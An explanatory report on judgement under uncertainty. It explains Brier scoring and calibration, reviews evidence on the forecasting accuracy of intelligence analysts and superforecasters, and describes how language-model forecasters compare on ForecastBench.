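# Judgement under uncertainty in large language models and human analysts

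## What does judging under uncertainty involve, and how is it scored?

Judgement under uncertainty means reaching a conclusion that someone will act on before the evidence is complete. Intelligence analysts, doctors, economic forecasters and people who price financial risk all do this. In the past few years, researchers have begun asking large language models to make similar judgements. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. Some of those researchers have concluded that the models already forecast as well as people do. Testing that claim requires a description of the task and a way to score it. Both existed before the models did, as the scoring comes mostly from weather forecasting and much of the thinking about the task comes from intelligence services.

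A human analyst is a professional who turns incomplete evidence into an assessment for a decision-maker. For example, a minister might ask an analyst whether a ceasefire signed last week by two sides in a civil war will hold for six months.

### What the analyst has to do

The question must be made more precise before anyone can answer it. *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no universally accepted definition of a ceasefire. The word "hold" is no clearer. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) lists every deadly clash on record between the Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas from mid-July 2015 to the end of November 2016. There were four, with five deaths in total. If one battle death ends a ceasefire, this one ended with the first of those clashes. If it takes 25, the ceasefire held, and the two sides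 signed their revised peace agreement shortly after the last clash. So the analyst may do best to begin with a clarifying question, which is a request for missing information made before answering. Here, the analyst could ask what the minister would count as a collapse.

The next step is to estimate the probability. A sensible starting point is the base rate, the share of similar cases in which the event occurred. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset*, count 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, but it is harder to decide which of them are similar. In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, a study of written agreements from 1990 to 2019, Sticher separates bare cessations of hostilities from "preliminary" ceasefires, which include some mechanism for compliance, and "definitive" ones, which provide for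 demobilisation and address the political dispute. If a single battle death counts as the end of a ceasefire, almost 70% of the bare cessations had ended after three months, compared with 50% of the preliminary ceasefires and 30% of the definitive ones. The share that lasts six months can be no larger than the share that lasts three.

In these figures, Sticher also counts a ceasefire as ended when the parties replace it with a new one. Her main analysis, which uses a higher death threshold, covers 190 agreements, of which 147 ended. The number drops to 73 when she counts only violence as failure. An analyst who took "ended" to mean "went back to war" would therefore start with far too high an estimate of the chance of renewed war.

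The analyst then adjusts for what is particular to this war: who the commanders are, whether monitors have arrived, and what happened last time. CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on how American analysts worded an estimate of a possible attack on Yugoslavia, says that analysts should decide how likely an event is before looking for language to convey that judgement.

The minister will also want to know how firm the number is. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017) that an estimate of 50% can come from a rigorous study that found an even contest, or from no study at all. They argue that "confidence" covers at least three separate things: how far the estimate rests on evidence about the case rather than on prior belief, how widely reasonable people could disagree about it, and how much it would probably change with more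 information. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out seven bands of likelihood, in which "likely" means 55–80%, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that senior readers were confused when the two appeared together.

Whether to act or wait depends partly on how much an estimate might change with further information. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) compares two presidential decisions to show that certainty alone settled neither. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and he asked them to find other ways of collecting information. By spring they had run out of ways, and the occupants might notice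 the surveillance or leave. Obama ordered the raid even though the probabilities he was given that bin Laden was there still ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. In 2007, President Bush had faced a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. His analysts were nearly certain that it was a military facility, but it was years away from producing weapons-grade material. Further study carried little risk, and partly for that reason he did not strike.

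Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the evidence or knowledge is insufficient. Intelligence analysts have limited room to abstain. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, and to deliver their analysis in time for the customer to act. It also tells them to identify critical gaps in the information and work with collectors to fill them. An analyst who knows little about a particular war can still give the base rate, label it as such, and name the two or three facts that would change the estimate.

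### Keeping score

If a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting six months, the outcome alone can't prove the estimate right or wrong. Only a series of forecasts can do that, and it shows two different qualities of the forecaster's judgement.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster whose probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify is overconfident, and one whose probabilities are less extreme is underconfident. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. Suppose that 40 of 100 ceasefires hold for six months, and a forecaster gave each a 40% chance of doing so. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate,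 so a minister could not use the forecasts to tell which ceasefires were more likely to fail.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both qualities. For N forecasts, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who is certain and wrong every time.

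The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a set of events an 80% chance, and 80% of them happen. Each event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each that doesn't scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the forecaster had overstated their confidence and said 95%, the average would have been worse, at 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825. The extra 0.0225 is 0.15², the square of the gap between the stated 95% and the observed 80%. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

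The result is general. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which is the unpredictability of the event. The other term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is best only when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The proportion of correct yes-or-no calls, which many papers on language models report as "accuracy", is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit.

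Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score of a whole set of forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a preprint from a company in Dubai, use his method to find out whether a system of language models fails through poor calibration or poor discrimination. The score equals the unpredictability of the set, plus the calibration error, minus a credit for discrimination. With 40 ceasefires in 100 holding, the unpredictability is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Imagine a forecaster who can sort the 100 into two halves, one in which 35 of 50 hold and one in which 5 of 50 do:

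| Forecaster | Calibration error | Credit for discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 40% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sorts the cases; says 70% and 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Sorts the cases; says 90% and 0% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.175 |

The overconfident sorter in the last row is worse calibrated than the forecaster who recites the base rate, but much more useful. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, using a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest looks badly calibrated on that small set, though anyone would prefer this forecast. It also has the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the flat forecast.

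The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only when a forecaster wants a good score on average. A contestant who wants to finish first out of hundreds does better to gamble, for instance by treating a coming election as already decided and fitting every other answer to that guess. Paleka and colleagues warn that a league table of models can likewise put a lucky gambler on top. The Brier score also has no way to score a refusal, so abstention needs its own scoring rule. For these and other reasons, Paleka and colleagues want researchers to report calibration and the logarithmic score as well. The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident misses far more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens.

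### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the assessment of the ceasefire is complete. The answer is therefore a sample from a probability distribution, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov put it, and the model can answer the same question with 60% one time and 70% the next.

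Training shapes those probabilities. The model first learns to predict the next token in a vast body of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts it so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. The penalty for a bad prediction is the logarithmic score, so this stage pushes the model towards honest probabilities, but only about text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers show it examples of good replies, train it on people's preferences between replies, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. This can change how sure the model sounds as well as what it can do. Many recent models also write out reasoning before the final answer. Some have search tools. The model writes a query, software runs it, and the results are added to the text from which the model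 continues. A model without such a tool has no information about last week's ceasefire except what is in the minister's question.

A language model's token probabilities estimate how a text will continue, not how likely an event is. Suppose the text so far is "The ceasefire will most likely" and the model gives 60% to "hold" and 25% to "collapse". The 60% is the estimated probability that the next word is "hold". "Last" and "survive" take a share of the probability although they make the same claim as "hold", and an opening in the style of a gloomy newspaper column may raise the probability of "collapse" even if nothing has changed on the ground. Token probabilities also differ from any forecast the model writes out. If it writes "70%", it may have given the token "70" a probability of 0.3, with "65" and "75" close behind. Neither number guarantees that events given a 70% forecast happen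 70% of the time. Researchers have several methods of reading a model's confidence, some of which use token probabilities, and they need to measure how well each one matches the outcomes.

The model also departs here from the CIA's order of work, in which the analyst is supposed to settle on a probability and then find the words. The model's procedure doesn't require it to have a probability before it produces the words, though it could have one, since it does a great deal of computation for each token.

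### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of forecasters needs to specify more than the model. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, define a forecaster as a particular model version with a particular prompt and a particular set of information, and a change in any of the three can change the score. Importantly, they also score every forecaster in a comparison on the same pool of questions.

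Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because rare events are easy to score well on. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another, who knows nothing special about the rare events but improves on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.1 and looks clearly better. One subject can also dominate a set. About half of the 6,402 questions they tabulate from ForecastBench, a running test that collects questions whose answers nobody knows yet, came from a single database of armed conflict and followed a few fixed templates. A question also needs a deadline before anyone can score the answer. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, carried a proposal that analysts check their estimates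 against a model's, with the example of ChatGPT rating a Russia–Ukraine peace deal "Possible (30–50%)". That rating may prompt useful discussion among analysts, but it has no date by which the deal must come.

Information is the condition that researchers find hardest to control. The clean method is to ask about the future and wait, but that takes months, so many researchers backtest instead, asking a model about past events that it supposedly has not heard of. The model may have been trained on data from after its official cutoff date. Search results can also reveal later information, even when they are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably in part because of the later pandemic. The question itself can give the answer away. If "Will Queen Elizabeth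 live to be 100?" can be graded in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely cited test set from 2024 had a flaw of this kind. Models may also find human forecasts of the same event online and copy them, in which case matching the crowd's accuracy is little evidence of forecasting skill. None of this proves that the published results are wrong, and Paleka and colleagues do not claim that it does. Analysts can also have the information advantage, when they have secret reporting that no public model has seen.

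Time matters both as the date of the forecast and as the effort spent on it, measured in hours for a person and in computation for a model. A week before the six months are up, almost anyone can say whether the ceasefire will last. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising several copies of one model, with the same tools, the same prompt template, no web search and the same limit on the length of each reply. They let total computation vary and reported how much was used. Even with these controls, 100 questions were too few to distinguish the arrangements, and no difference between any pair remained statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

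Finally, groups have a mathematical advantage over individuals. If one forecaster says 50% and another says 90% about an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. An averaged forecast never has a worse Brier score than the forecasters' average score, and it has a better one whenever they disagree. Models benefit from this too. Peng and colleagues sorted 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping. They then combined pairs of forecasters that were each weaker than the best in their group, using weights learned from earlier data. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one such pair matched or beat the best forecaster. Each group had about 70 candidate pairs on average, so this doesn't show that a pair chosen at random would do as well. Still, a test that compares one model with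 the average of a human crowd, or a panel of models with one analyst, partly measures the benefit of averaging.

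## How well do human analysts judge under uncertainty?

Few intelligence services know how accurate their forecasts are, because analysts rarely attach numbers to their judgements and their employers rarely check what happened. Evidence on human accuracy therefore comes from a handful of studies, and the results from the two largest sets of judgements by national security professionals conflict. Canadian intelligence analysts were accurate and somewhat too cautious. Military officers and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners were so overconfident that most of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

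### Six years of Canadian forecasts

The Canadian evidence comes from the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior government officials. Alan Barnes, who ran its Middle East and Africa division, gave his analysts probability words with fixed numerical meanings. In the magazine Policy Options, the behavioural scientist David Mandel explains that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. Government readers saw only the words, but the internal versions of the reports kept the numbers, so Mandel and Barnes could score the analysts' judgements.

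Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 3,881 judgements from the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011. About 60% were plain forecasts, such as that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war in the next six months. The rest were explanations of events or conditional forecasts such as "if X happens, Y is likely". Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts with words too vague to be given a number, such as "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the forecasts that did have numbers, because it was unclear whether the event had happened. After a few smaller exclusions, they had 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts. Two experts from outside the division coded the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

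The average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of such events as the probability would have scored 0.24, the same as in the example of 100 ceasefires of which 40 hold. The analysts' discrimination lowered that score by 0.182, or 76%, and their calibration error raised it by 0.016. In 94% of cases, the forecast was on the correct side of 50%.

Mandel and Barnes also used a measure of discrimination that ignores calibration. It shows how often analysts gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, when one of each is picked at random. Guessing would score 50%. Senior analysts scored 95% and junior analysts 91%. The seniors generally had more than four years in the secretariat, and they made about two-thirds of the forecasts. The two groups may have worked on different questions, so experience may not explain the whole gap.

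The analysts' stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mainly because the probabilities were not extreme enough. Few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so the analysts were not simply staying near the middle of the scale. They were most underconfident on the forecasts that expert coders rated as difficult or as important to policy. The result for difficult forecasts is unusual because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions.

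Leaving out the unclear cases could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes added those cases back. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when they gave partial scores to unclear outcomes, and to 0.097 when they counted every vague forecast as 50%. Both scores are still far better than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed roughly a decade of this Canadian research and added new analyses of the same data. They also report high accuracy and significant underconfidence, whether or not the analysts had put numbers on their forecasts. Writing down a number therefore can't explain these analysts' accuracy. Because the data overlap, these findings extend the 2014 result more than they replicate it.

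### Officials who were too sure

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey, conducted between 2015 and 2023, of 1,894 people at four military education institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers. The rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies, so only some were professional analysts. Participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, producing more than 60,000 estimates in total. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

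When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. They generally gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain in every answer.

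The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others for the chances of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%. Friedman connects this bias to American analysts' mistaken conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets. He argues that analysts should estimate the chances of several explanations side by side, because people asked about just one tend to agree with it.

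Political experts have an equally discouraging record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected their forecasts over many years for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Mandel and Barnes report that his experts were overconfident and that experience made no difference to their accuracy. The experts were more accurate than undergraduates but less accurate than the better statistical models. Even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, add that specialists did no better than people forecasting outside their field.

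### Why the results differ

The tasks differed, which is part of the explanation. Friedman's officials answered a survey on their own, and he presents the results as a measure of intuition. One analyst drafted each Canadian forecast, a manager reviewed it, and colleagues and other officials often commented on the draft. Mandel and Barnes describe the resulting forecasts as products of the organisation. A test that gives a professional and a language model the same question and a few minutes to answer therefore compares the model with human intuition, not with a finished assessment.

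Selection also affects the comparison. The officials had to put a probability on every statement, but the Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts and could leave one out or use "might" when the evidence was thin. Their scores mostly cover the cases in which they did neither.

Their questions may also have been easier. Most pairs of countries do not go to war in any six months, so an analyst who predicts peace will usually be right. Mandel and Barnes reply that easy questions can't explain the underconfidence, because it was greater on the harder ones. That is a good answer about calibration, but it does not show that the analysts would have discriminated as well on Tetlock's questions. The contrast between 76% and 20% may therefore partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

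Mandel and Barnes give most weight to accountability as an explanation. Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their forecasts anonymously and in bulk. The Canadian analysts had to defend each forecast to their managers and to sceptical readers, and a mistake on an important question could have serious consequences. The analysts' extra caution on important forecasts fits this explanation, as does an earlier laboratory experiment in which people who had to account for their predictions of others' personalities were less overconfident. But nobody randomly assigned the Canadian analysts to more or less scrutiny. Friedman considers it plausible that an organisation can reduce its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. He also cites a counterexample. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal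 and heavily reviewed, and found that they were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

Friedman's data rule out two other explanations for the difference between the Canadians and the officials. The officials were, if anything, more overconfident in their 2,546 forecasts than in their answers about current facts, so the difference doesn't arise because the Canadians were predicting and the officials were recalling. Unfamiliarity with percentages doesn't explain it either, because officials who answered in words were also overconfident.

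### Putting a probability into words

Most analysts express probability in words such as "likely" or "almost certain" rather than in numbers. Sherman Kent, the CIA officer who wrote the essay about the Yugoslavia estimate mentioned earlier, called these "words of estimative probability". In that estimate, Kent and his colleagues called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a reader at the State Department had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

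A misunderstanding of that size makes a reader's forecast much less accurate. If the true probability is 80% and the reader takes it to be 20%, the reader's expected Brier score is worse by 0.6², or 0.36. That increase alone is more than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing would score by saying 50%.

Kent's remedy was to fix the meanings. He proposed, for instance, that "almost certain" should stand for about 93% and "probable" for about 75%, with some margin on either side. He called the colleagues who disliked this "poets". The poets held out for decades, but the US directive on analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, now sets these ranges:

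| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scale works only if readers know it, and scales differ between countries. In Barnes's division in Canada, "almost certain" meant 90%, which an American analyst would have to call "very likely". Mandel and Irwin found that the Canadian forecasts lost a substantial part of their accuracy if readers interpreted the words in their own way, and they recommend printing the numbers.

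A shared vocabulary does not cure overconfidence either. Friedman had some officials answer with a similar list of words then in use in the US intelligence community. Statements that they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Those to which they gave a "remote chance" were true only 12% of the time, so the lean towards believing a statement also survived the change from numbers to words. (How language models use and interpret such words is a matter for a later section.)

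### What makes judgement better

About two minutes of training can reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, Friedman used a graph to show a random group of officials how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not seen the material, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. Their score was still worse than they would have got by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman can't say how long the effect lasts.

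Moore and colleagues used three years of data from the Good Judgment Project to study how well people judge under uncertainty. The project, which they ran, was a research team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, set up to improve geopolitical forecasting. Its 2,860 forecasters made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. Most were not intelligence professionals, but they were well educated and many spent hours each week on the task. IARPA tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening, so few of the questions were easy.

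These forecasters were well calibrated. On average, they gave a 65.4% probability to the outcome they thought most likely, and it happened 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the overconfidence as 3%. But forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training covered base rates, averaging different opinions, using statistical models, and common biases, including overconfidence.

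| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mostly by lowering forecasters' confidence, and working in teams helped mostly by raising their accuracy. Both benefits lasted through the tournament year. Practice alone helped less, and forecasters with two or three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one. Forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate. Unlike Tetlock's experts, the forecasters also received regular feedback on their scores.

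Intelligence services have put more of their effort into structured techniques, which break an analysis into fixed steps. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis. Only inconsistencies count towards a hypothesis's score, and the hypothesis with the fewest is supposed to be the most likely. This is meant to stop analysts from looking only for support for their favourite hypothesis, but it also means that strong evidence for a hypothesis adds nothing to its score.

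In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts either to use this technique, after training in it, or to work however they liked. In the fictional problem they were given, a detainee came from one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a region's population. The analysts received 12 facts about the detainee and the frequency of each characteristic in each tribe. Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining base rates with evidence, gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes if the characteristics are independent within each tribe. Analysts who worked freely missed these figures by an average of 21 percentage points, and those who used the technique missed by 26, a difference that could be due to chance. The technique helped analysts recognise which facts were informative, but there was no sign that it made their probabilities more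 accurate.

Many of the answers were incoherent. The detainee belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% for the analysts who worked freely and 177% for the others. The researchers corrected each set of answers by replacing it with the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, if an analyst said 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which is 20 points too many, they lowered each figure by five points. This correction cut the average error for the whole group from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%.

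The 61% is less impressive when compared with two simple alternatives. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, which is better than the average analyst even after correction. Repeating the population shares and ignoring all 12 facts would have produced an error of 9.5 points, about the same as averaging the corrected judgments of 50 analysts. The participants had worked as analysts for only about 14 months on average, and this was a single artificial problem. Still, the problem gave them all the information they needed, which is rarely true at work.

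Another kind of correction works on calibration. Recalibration means adjusting probabilities after an analyst has given them, using past errors, so that they fit observed frequencies better. Because the Canadian forecasts were too cautious, Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Values of a above 1 push probabilities towards 0 or 100%. The best value for these forecasts was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. With that value, the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies shrank from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another point on the division's own scale, reduced the gap almost as much, to 4.6 points.

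There are reasons to be cautious about Mandel and Barnes's adjustment. They chose its size using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement. The simpler version also turns 90% into 100%, so if even one event forecast that way didn't happen, the logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty. Mandel and Barnes advise other services to study their own records before copying the adjustment. It would make the judgements of people like Friedman's officials less accurate.

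### Reports, markets and the 30% claim

A prediction market, like averaging, combines analysts' judgements. The US intelligence agencies have run one on a classified network. Analysts use points to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price of a share serves as the forecast. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared this market with traditional intelligence reports on 99 questions drawn from the reports. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each implied. On average, the market's forecasts were 11 percentage points closer to the truth than these estimates.

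Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...*, disputes that conclusion. The five readers made their own forecasts before reading the reports, and he doubts that they could set those forecasts aside when estimating what the reports implied. Their first forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, nearly the same as the market's 0.188, while their estimates of what the reports implied scored 0.252. The new forecasts they made after reading the reports scored 0.150, slightly better than the market, though that difference could be due to chance.

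These numbers may mean that the reports contained useful information but the wording obscured the probabilities. Two or more readers estimated the implied probability for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart. The market also had advantages, because its participants volunteered, chose their questions and received feedback, while analysts who write reports mostly work on the topics they are given.

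The same market is the basis for a much more famous claim, that superforecasters are about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, and researchers now also use them as a benchmark for language models. The claim reached the public in November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications. It remains unclear which data the figure was based on.

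People often cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues in support. It compared the Good Judgment Project with the classified market on 139 questions. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the market's 0.23. But Oliver, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these forecasts ran until May 2014, so they can't have been the basis for a column from November 2013. He also objects that the winning forecasts pooled thousands of regular forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters, which would mean the paper did not test superforecasters on their own.

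The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, calls the 30% claim a common misconception and attributes part of the gap to the project's weighting algorithm, which performs better than a prediction market. A remark that AI Impacts quotes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* supports this. According to the remark, the project beat the classified market by "25 or 30 percent", and superforecasters beat the project's own public market by about the same margin. If both figures are right, the market of analysts with secret information and the market of outsiders without it were about equally good, which suggests that secret information helped little, at least on questions like these. Much of the 30% may therefore reflect a better way of pooling forecasts, rather than a difference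 between the people.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with skilled generalists. In the best of these studies, which was about health, the two groups performed similarly.

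## Do language models forecast as accurately as expert humans?

The best forecasting systems built on language models now do about as well as top human forecasters on questions that anyone can research and that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes mainly from ForecastBench, which compares models with superforecasters, and from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, which compare them with professional forecasters. In both, the remaining gap is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that models and people are equally accurate, and few of the questions resemble those a minister would ask an analyst.

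### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench and regularly sends out new questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software writes by filling templates with figures from sources such as the ACLED conflict database, the FRED economic series, Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. The other half are "market questions", which FRI takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites, including Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events. Doing well on dataset questions mostly depends on looking up data and working out base rates, which models do quickly.

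Each market question comes with a price, which serves as the market's forecast. A price of 36 cents on the dollar implies a probability of about 36%. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, explains that forecasters see the price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw it too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

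Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. The overall score gives those 57 questions as much weight as their 521 dataset questions.

The superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges. FRI therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. For a market question, the adjustment subtracts the market's own error:

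Adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, so a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. If the market gave an event a 60% chance, a forecaster gave it 70% and it happened, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. The superforecasters' average Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173.

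FRI then adds back the market's average error over all resolved market questions and converts the total, S, into a "Brier Index" of 100 × (1 − √S). Someone who always says 50% gets 50 points and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed, because the market's average error rose by 37% to 0.0769 as harder questions resolved. Index scores from different months are therefore not comparable.

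### The claim of parity

Before July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, a gap it described as about a year of model progress. FRI extended the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Cassi AI's system led, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which FRI had not seen any model do before. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 submissions now ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard.

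"Parity" here means that a statistical test did not find a difference in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting equal accuracy. The systems may be as accurate as the superforecasters, or there may have been too few questions to detect a difference.

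The number of questions affects how precisely these scores can be estimated. Dominus puts the 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted market score at −0.0354 to −0.0016, or about 0.017 on either side of the estimate. That margin is as large as the overall lead FRI had reported earlier. Cassi's adjusted market score is −0.0220, only 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'.

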